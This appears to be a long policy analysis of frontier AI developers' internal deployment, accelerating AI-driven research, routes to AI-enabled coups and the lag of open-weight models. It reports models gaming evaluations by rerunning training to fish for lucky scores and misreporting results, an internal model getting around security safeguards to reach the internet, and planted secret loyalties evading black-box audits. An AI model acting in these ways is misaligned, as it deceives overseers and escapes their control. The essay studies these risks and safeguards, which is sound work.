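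In a partial reversal of its 1990s aims, the NSA in 2026 wants people to adopt stronger encryption quickly, and it is trying to restrict research on attacks instead of the sale of protection. Its task within the United States is also much easier than in the 1990s, when any competent programmer could write encryption software. Only a few companies have the models and computing power behind the 2026 findings, and three of them reportedly stopped work when the agency asked. The new rules would have the same weakness abroad as the old ones. The United States cannot require a Chinese developer to get a license for its research, and anyone who obtained a written account of an attack could copy it as easily as the programs in Schneier's book.

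## Developers that keep their best models for their own research

A developer can use a powerful model to build the next one. The model can write code for experiments, generate training data and check training runs for faults. If this makes the research faster, the next model arrives sooner and can speed up the work after that. Rivals with only older models get less of this help. The developer gains this advantage even if no one outside the company uses the model.

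Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company is best able to extend its lead. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, so automating their work would be especially profitable. Stix and colleagues also expect developers to release less as they compete, and to keep some systems entirely to themselves. They warn that power could build up inside such a company without anyone outside noticing.

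Selling a model helps rivals catch up and uses chips that could run experiments. But sales pay for more chips, so a developer seems more likely to delay a release than to stop selling.

A delay before release can still be useful to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely internally during the later stages of its development. Anthropic's staff reported that the model made them four times as productive on average. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does important research work inside its developer as internally deployed, even if customers can use it too, whereas Stix and colleagues count only models that outsiders cannot use. Nearly every leading developer deploys models internally under the broader definition, but a developer gains an advantage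 over its rivals mainly during the months when only its own staff have the model.

### How far a lead could grow

Suppose a leader is three months ahead, meaning that its rivals would need three months to match its current model. For the next 12 months it progresses at m times their pace. (This m is unrelated to the one in the contest formula.) The leader makes 12m months of progress, measured at the rivals' pace, while they make 12, so its lead in months becomes

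3 + 12(m − 1)

The lead grows to 5.4 months if m is 1.2 and to 15 months if m is 2. In the second case, a capability the leader gained at the end of the year would stay exclusive for 15 months, provided its rivals did not speed up.

This assumes that rivals learn nothing from the leader. In practice, researchers change jobs and take ideas with them, companies publish papers, and spies steal files. Even a rumour that a method works can save a competitor months of work, much as knowing that an atomic bomb was possible helped the Soviet Union. The table shows the lead after 12 months if rivals also close a fixed share of the gap each month in these ways.

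| Leader's pace compared with rivals' (m) | Rivals recover nothing | 5% of the gap a month | 10% of the gap a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 months | 1.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 1.2 | 5.4 months | 3.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 1.5 | 9.0 months | 6.2 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 15.0 months | 10.8 months | 8.0 months |

If a leading developer progresses 20% faster than its rivals, but leaks let them close 10% of the gap each month, its lead eventually settles at two months. At that point, it gains 0.2 months each month through speed and loses 0.2 through leaks. If it were twice as fast as its rivals, the lead would settle at ten months.

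Nobody seems to have measured how much of a gap rivals recover. They probably recover less when a developer keeps its model internal, because they cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot query. Keeping the model internal may also raise m, since rivals cannot use the model in their own research.

So far, developers' leads have been short. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Either the leaders have not been much faster than their rivals, or much of their research has leaked. Either could change if models take over more of the research.

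### Whether software progress can feed itself

The table keeps m constant, but m would rise if each new model sped up research more than the last. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI that can do all the work of AI research. Such systems could find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find better algorithms still. But researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more effort than the one before.

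Which effect wins depends on the returns to research effort, usually written r. This is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research the AI systems can do in a month. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

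Whenever r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If r is 1, each takes six months. If r is 0.5, they take 12, 24 and 48 months, and the feedback fades even though AI is doing all the work.

Eth and Davidson conclude from evidence on past algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden guess that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years' progress in that time at about 20%. Even a three-year gain would turn a lead of a few months into one of several years if rivals had not yet automated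 their own research.

The main objection is that researchers need computing power as well as ideas. They have to test a new training method to know whether it works, and some methods show their value only in large experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. Training a new model from scratch also takes months. Eth and Davidson argue that there are ways around both limits. For example, better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them.

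The dispute is partly about how well labour can substitute for computing power. If research speed is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing power, then 100 times as much labour on the same chips makes research ten times as fast. If every project needs the two in fixed proportions, the extra labour adds nothing. Past evidence can't easily settle this, because AI companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time. If computing power for experiments is the main constraint, the developer with the most chips may progress faster than the one with the best model, which would make internal deployment a much weaker source of power.

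### How fast research is going at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models, so the exact share is doubtful, though the steep rise over six months is harder to dismiss.

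The amount of code is a poor measure of research speed, as Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has argued about earlier Anthropic figures. Suppose a researcher spends half of a five-day week writing code and the other half choosing problems, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding 45 times as fast, the coding takes less than half an hour but the rest still takes two and a half days, so the researcher finishes the week's work a little less than twice as fast.

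METR has made the most serious attempt to measure the overall effect. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of its staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from August to October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain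 the acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, METR also found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

These estimates are uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic was therefore limiting the kind of leaks that shrink a developer's lead.

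If Anthropic's pace has doubled but its rivals have sped up just as much, m is still 1 and Anthropic's lead is unchanged. OpenAI also uses its models for research, but METR did not study it in the same way. The lower figure of 1.4 might mean that Anthropic has accelerated more than other developers, but it could also come from differences in how well the benchmarks fit their models. On this evidence, m is probably well below 2.

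Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the study. A model's abilities depend on algorithms and on training compute, the computing power used to build it. If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress through algorithms alone, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Under the square-root rule, this requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses the current figure is about ten, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally.

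Cotra calls METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also supports part of the objection about computing power, because in it ten times the labour only doubles the rate of progress. She assumes the square-root rule, so the calculation's agreement with the staff's own estimates is encouraging but not strong confirmation.

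Anthropic has a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. By Cotra's account, a model meets it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

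### Tests of research without human help

AI models have performed much worse when they have had to do a whole research project alone. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. The human technique trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) report that each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips and no internet access.

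On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch's adjustment for the slowdown lowered the figure to 15%, and Sol seemed to have copied earlier methods to achieve even that. Claude Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its technique brought none. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up.

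Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably knew of the human technique from their training data but still failed to match it. This suggests that models struggle to carry out research ideas, not just to think of them.

Epoch compared the models with one published technique, and human researchers might also have failed to find something as good on the same budget. But Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar result that July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

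These tests bear on Narayanan's argument that secrecy limits capability because models learn through deployment. AI research seems to fall somewhere between chess and driving. A computer can score a new training method automatically, so a developer can make its models better at AI research without customers. But the models in Epoch's test raised some of their scores by exploiting random variation, so they learned nothing useful from those scores and someone still had to check the work.

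The failures don't rule out that models greatly speed up research at Anthropic, where people choose the questions and throw out bad results. A model that can't complete a project alone may still save its supervisors weeks of engineering. The runaway loop Eth and Davidson describe would require models to take over those decisions too, because people would otherwise become the bottleneck once the rest of the work was fast enough. The evidence therefore better supports a developer gaining months on its rivals this way than gaining years.

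*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. Unreleased models may be even better at these skills.

### The pause in general release

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. On 30 November, he announced several changes at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until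 January.

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit on self-improvement.

Anthropic's staff must wait two weeks before using a new model to build the next one, but they can use it immediately for other work, such as safety research. The public must wait until the company resumes general releases, and Anthropic has not set a date for that.

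Suppose Anthropic finishes a model on 1 February and releases it on 1 August. From 15 February, five and a half months before the release, its researchers can use the model to improve later ones. If research goes 1.5 times as fast with this model as with the best public one, Anthropic gains 2.75 months on any developer that has only the public one. OpenAI and Google have unreleased models of their own, so they would lose much less. Universities, smaller companies and outside safety researchers would fall furthest behind.

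The gap between a company's internal and public models also widens as progress accelerates. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month delay in release leaves the public as far behind as a one-year delay did before. People who judge AI by the models they can use would increasingly be judging outdated ones.

Anthropic does not seem to have designed the pause to build a lead. The company gives up sales by pausing, and the six-week training delay alone could erase almost half of a three-month lead if its rivals keep training. Releasing models quickly would narrow the gap but give attackers better tools. The company could instead narrow it by waiting longer before using a new model for research. If that wait lasted as long as the pause in release, its researchers would have no head start with the model.

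Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. If six more generations of Claude separated the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, an assumption he considers optimistic, the six waits would total only 84 days. A much longer wait would hurt a company that acted alone, which is presumably why Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that would also bind its competitors.

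Holding a model back from the public does not remove the risks inside the company. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent examiners with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see a gap that public benchmarks miss, though METR's experience suggests that they may not be free to describe it.

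*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies volunteer. Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose, in more detail than existing laws require. The list includes how far internal models have moved ahead of public ones, what share of a company's internal computing the internal models use, how long those models work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would also report some benchmark scores after each major internal update, or at least every 90 days.

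Disclosure could also speed up the race. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that if a company revealed it was moving many of its chips from serving customers to its own research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive figures only to regulators and trusted auditors. This would protect the company's methods, but smaller developers and the public would still have little idea how far behind they were.

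## From exclusive access to political control

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office strips the courts and the legislature of their power to restrain the executive, often over many years, as happened in Venezuela. Both kinds have always required the help of many people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace those people. A head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company might then be able to seize power, even in an established democracy.

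No such coup has occurred, so the evidence consists of argument and analogy. Davidson and his co-authors also describe AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can do physical work through robots. In April 2025 they considered such AI far beyond existing systems. Models have since become very good at hacking, but as of November 2026 they could not match Epoch AI's staff at ordinary research work.

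### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues' first concern is that a leader could replace these people with AI that obeys only the leader. In one of their scenarios, a country hurries to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson said he could not be confident that American law forbids such an army, because the framers of the Constitution did not foresee one.

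An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A chief executive might replace the company's researchers with obedient AI, then order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the armed forces would buy weapons designed or controlled by one of them. Inspectors could miss the loyalty if their own AI was much weaker than the company's.

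The remaining risk is exclusive access to abilities that help with a coup. A developer's lead might grow as its models speed up its research, and it would probably keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and from most of its staff. Senior executives or officials could exempt themselves from those limits and use the model to plan, hack or design weapons, or to plant hidden loyalties that nobody else could find.

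### How much adoption each route needs

Some of these routes work only after armed forces have adopted AI widely. Others depend more on what the plotters hold themselves.

| Route to power | Adoption needed first | What the plotters still need |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly loyal to a leader | Wide use in the armed forces | Enough authority to decide whom it obeys |
| Military AI with a hidden loyalty | Wide use in the armed forces | Control over training, and inspectors who miss the loyalty |
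| Hacking military AI | Wide use in the armed forces | A way into many systems at once |
| Secretly building a robot army | None by the state | Factories, materials and electricity |
| Outmanoeuvring opponents politically | Little | Voters, party allies and officials |
| Deceiving officers during an ordinary coup | Little, or one AI adviser that many officers trust | Soldiers to occupy key buildings |

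Slow adoption of military AI offers real protection against the routes to political control that depend on it. If an army tried robots on minor jobs first, legislators would have time to object. Davidson and colleagues reply that fear of a rival could rush adoption, and that plotters need only part of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

Even when only one company or state has a hacking capability, its usefulness depends on what technology the target has adopted. EternalBlue, for example, worked only against computers running Windows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack can disable a country's weapons or give the attacker control of them. That applies only to weapons a computer can operate. Against an army of human soldiers, a hacker could cut communications or power but would still have nobody to send into the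 parliament building.

A secret build-up comes closest to gaining power without others adopting the AI. In Davidson and colleagues' scenario, a company automates its own workforce, builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots, and orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break the company up. But the company first raises trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, so presumably it has millions of customers and the government has watched it grow for some time. The factories are also a bottleneck, as they were for the atomic bomb. A model might design a drone in an afternoon, but the company would still need chips, explosives and somewhere to assemble the drones.

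Davidson said on AXRP that the case for exclusive access being enough for an executive coup was "a lot less clear" than the case for loyal military AI. He thought a leader would most obviously use the access to get advice on how to have loyal systems adopted. Believing that a leader could succeed without such systems requires accepting what he called more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence, such as that automated factories could quickly produce overwhelming weapons. On his account, an exclusive capability is dangerous mainly because it could help someone control a technology that then spreads.

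### Coups as a problem of coordination

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes coups as coordination games, in which each person has "an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Other scholars had treated coups as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections among officers, which the more popular side wins.

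Suppose a soldier loses 10 by backing a coup that fails, 5 by resisting one that succeeds, and nothing by being on the winning side. If the soldier gives the coup a probability p of succeeding, the expected loss is 10(1 − p) from backing it and 5p from resisting it, so backing it is safer whenever p is above two thirds. A broadcast that raises p from 50% to 70% would change the soldier's decision without changing anyone's opinion of the government. If enough soldiers reason this way, their support makes the coup succeed, as the broadcast predicted.

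This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, reports that the leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The coup's leaders came to doubt that their troops would obey, and they cancelled an attack on the parliament.

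Singh's theory makes one of Forethought's less futuristic scenarios more believable. In this scenario, which requires soldiers but no robots, a few officers with exclusive hacking tools break into an AI adviser that most of the armed forces use, and they use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Yet controlling one channel may not be enough. In Orbach's account of the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, rebels took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Plotters would have to silence phones and foreign media too, and officers who know that AI can fake an announcement may be slower to believe one.

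Orbach also doubts that Singh's findings apply everywhere, since seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Singh plays down ideology, but soldiers' shared beliefs about who has the right to rule affect which claims of victory they find credible. In 1936, junior officers who had occupied central Tokyo lost their remaining support once the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. These shared beliefs probably help explain why military coups are so rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to defend the constitution. Deceiving such an army would be hard, so replacing it with machines is the more serious danger.

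Singh's game would not apply to military AI, which has no fear of being on the losing side. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a plotter might need the loyalty of only 10% of military AI if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. But if developers trained that 90% to defend the lawful authorities, rumours about who was winning would not change its behaviour, and a coup could be harder than it is against human soldiers.

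The threat of war might also discourage coups. In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), McMahon and Slantchev model a state whose army is strong enough to overthrow it. A disloyal army has to defeat the government and then the state's foreign enemy, so a growing foreign threat makes it more loyal. Davidson and colleagues expect foreign threats to raise the risk of a coup by rushing deployment. Both effects could be real, but the first depends on a coup weakening the country's defences. Robots that fought just as well after a coup would remove much of that restraint.

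### Ruling without other people's help

A group that seizes power must also keep it. Davidson recalled a junta in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a regime needs, so strikes and resignations would no longer work.

Ruling without people's cooperation would take far more AI adoption than the coup itself. A ruler who had only an exclusive model and a small robot force would still rely on people to run power stations, collect taxes and grow food. Until AI had spread through most of the economy, those people could resist by refusing to work. Partial automation could still weaken resistance considerably. A few thousand machines might disperse a protest that soldiers would refuse to attack, and a small office using AI could do surveillance that once took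 thousands of informers. AI seems likely to reduce the number of people a ruler needs long before it removes the need entirely.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes the checks and balances that might prevent such a takeover as already weak. Legislatures often lack the access and capacity to supervise government AI, and as AI replaces officials, there may be nobody left to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

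*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues almost the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Its reasons are that machines can only simulate loyalty to a nation or party, autonomous agents may develop in ways the regime can't control, and automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar problem for companies. An executive who can train a model to hide its loyalty from others should worry that the model is hiding its real aims from the executive. Davidson answered that the company could keep some tests secret from the model, and that a company willing to sell the model widely had already accepted most of this risk. But he agreed that a plotter would have to push the AI into the armed forces faster than a cautious company would, so fear of losing control might deter some plotters.

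Davidson also pointed out other obstacles. Someone could discover a hidden loyalty years later by applying better tests to a stored copy of the model. Real armed forces would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and controlling all of them through one company's model might be impossible. When pressed for a number, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he called "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether it should be higher because companies and presidents offer separate routes. The figure is only a rough indication of how seriously he takes the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain why the means of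 correcting it would fail.

### Revised views after Mythos

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 made exclusive access less hypothetical. In his Atlantic article *Claude Mythos Is Everyone’s Problem*, Wong (2026) wrote that, in theory, "nothing governs these companies other than their own morals and their investors". The American government disproved part of this claim in June, when it took Anthropic's two newest models off the market within hours. This suggests that officials may be better placed than executives to take over an exclusive capability.

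*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that the Mythos model reduced the number of people a coup would need. In the post's scenario, a small group gets early access to AI hacking tools, finds weak points in politically important infrastructure, and times an attack for an election or a succession crisis. The resulting confusion weakens institutions, and the group uses its existing political or security connections to claim authority while defenders struggle to respond.

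The post concludes that Mythos made the hacking and the timing of the attack more plausible. It does not claim the same for the takeover afterwards, which still depends on people. Singh's theory suggests that this is the hardest part, because cutting the power on election night doesn't determine whom soldiers obey. One commenter, who claimed experience as a hacker, said that skilled amateurs can already break into important systems with ordinary tools and that the exploit rarely decides the outcome. In the discussion, the post's author guessed that the states most at risk would be those with weak institutions, a few critical networks and poor civilian control of the army.

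The same commenter applied Singh's theory to Anthropic, comparing Mythos to the radio station in Libya's 1969 coup. The commenter argued that a unique asset like this puts pressure on everyone around it until a political actor gains control of it, its owner uses it to seize power, or it stops being unique. By the end of 2026, there was no sign that Anthropic had tried to seize power. OpenAI had matched Mythos's hacking ability within weeks, and the American government had gained early access to new models and considerable influence over their release.

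### Safeguards and what they cost

Davidson and colleagues want several independent parties to have access to any capability that could help with a coup. They would make strategic planning tools public where possible and give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. They would not share weapons design widely, but would have more than one government body supervise it. Each additional holder is another possible source of leaks, as Anthropic found when outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. The choice of holders also matters, because giving a model to banks and software companies helps them repair their systems but does little to help a legislature resist a president.

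Audits for hidden loyalties have a different drawback. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model usually missed loyalties that researchers had planted, whereas checking the training data worked much better. Auditors would therefore need access to a developer's most valuable secrets. Davidson also suggested that developers deposit a copy of each model in a secure store, so that auditors could test it again years later with better methods. This might deter a plotter who expected to destroy the evidence, but it would also create another copy that thieves could steal.

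Rules on internal use would apply even to a company's most senior executives. Models would refuse to help plant hidden loyalties, several people would have to approve large training runs, and reviewers would check records of how staff used the models. These rules slow research and can block legitimate work, because a safety researcher testing an audit may plant a hidden loyalty just as a plotter would.

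Another problem with requiring AI to obey the law strictly is that it might prevent some changes for the better. Davidson conceded this when Filan noted that American independence was illegal. Davidson suggested that AI could predict how judges acting in good faith would rule. But Forethought warns that if AI deferred completely to any committee, that committee could stage a coup.

A government could also buy military AI from several developers. Davidson imagined one company's system controlling a robot while another company's system could shut it down. The government would have to pay for both systems and make them work together, and the protection would fail if both companies had designed their systems with the same underlying model. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to cut off one that objects to its plans, as the Department of Defense did with Anthropic. This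 helps protect the government from a disloyal company, but it also makes companies less able to restrain the government.

Fear of a coup can lead a government to concentrate power. A president who worried about an AI company's ambitions could put allies in charge of supervising it, or merge the leading developers into one national project. Davidson and colleagues advise against a single project unless other dangers require it, because all government AI systems might then share the same hidden loyalty or flaw. On AXRP, Davidson said that a very carefully designed national project could still be safer than the weak rules of the time, though he preferred several regulated developers. The American screening scheme keeps the developers separate, but it gives early access to the NSA, which is part of the executive branch. Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing information about frontier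 AI capabilities with legislators from every major party, who have the strongest reason to watch for misuse by a president.

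## Open-weight models as a check

A competitor can end a monopoly on a capability without anyone's permission by building an equally good model. If it keeps the model private, only two companies have the capability, but if it publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with enough computers can download and run it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in 2026 they were months behind the leading American models.

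### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

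Epoch AI has a separate index for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160 on it in October. This score fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months. By then, the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

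The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, both tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and several longer simulated network attacks. CAISI also tested general ability.

| Source | Ability tested | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
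| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |
| Raschka | General | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model | Claude Fable 5 | 6 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

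The lag in cybersecurity seems to have shrunk from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. It is also at the short end of the range Amodei gave in May, when he said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Most of these figures are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch's average general lag for the first five months of 2026 was four months if an open model only had to come close enough that chance could explain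 the difference, and six months if its estimated score had to be higher.

All of these lags measure how long ago the leading models were as capable as open models are now. For a company excluded from the best model, it would be more useful to know how long it must wait for an open model to match it. scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and points out that estimating it requires a forecast.

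According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. The length of task they could handle had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. By a rough calculation from these figures, closed models had been at the open models' level about 4.4 months earlier, and open models would need about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' current level if they kept up their pace. But the same trends would put open models ahead within a year, which is a good reason not to extend them very far.

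### The distance to unreleased models

A developer's own staff usually have a model before the public does, so an open model trails the leader's best internal model by more than the published lag. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before announcing it. If the company also used Fable 5.1 internally for 42 days before release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 135 days behind Anthropic on 3 December (the published lag of 93 days plus 42).

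Suppose a leading developer keeps its next model internal for 180 days. The effect on its exclusivity period depends on whether followers need access to the model to match it.

| | Followers work independently | Followers need the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Open model matches the leader's after | 135 days | 180 + 93 = 273 days |
| Open model arrives | 45 days before the leader's release | 93 days after the leader's release |
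| Published lag | None, because the open model seems to be ahead | 93 days, as before |

If followers work independently, withholding the model gives the leader no extra time, but outsiders would think that open models had overtaken closed ones. If followers need the model, withholding it doubles the time the leader has the capability to itself, while the published lag stays the same. Outsiders couldn't work out the leader's real advantage from public scores in either case.

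This matters more now that Anthropic has paused general releases. If published lags shrink in 2027, Chinese developers may have caught up, or Anthropic may be holding back its best models. To tell which, researchers would need to know when each company first used its models internally.

Mythos Preview, which the public could never use, shows how long the full period can be. In mid-October, nearly eight months after Anthropic's staff got the model, the best open model scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, still below Mythos Preview's 165.

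### How followers catch up

Followers can learn from a leader's published research, hire its staff, steal its files, or work independently. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Distillation is impossible if the developer never offers the model to outsiders.

Analysts disagree about how much this would hurt followers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, judged that distillation of American models had contributed relatively little to it, if anything. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, agrees that distillation does not explain the whole Chinese lead in open models, since Chinese developers have excellent researchers and strong models of their own. But it argues that distillation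 makes the last and most expensive step towards the frontier much cheaper.

These views are compatible, because distillation could account for little of a model's total ability and still save its developer several months at the end. Both views are outsiders' judgements, and a developer that relied on distillation would have little reason to admit it.

American developers have tried to block distillation, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Sequoia expects such measures to make it slower and more expensive, but not to stop state-backed efforts. In its view, every new Western model gives Chinese developers another model to distill. A company can prevent this only by keeping the model for internal use.

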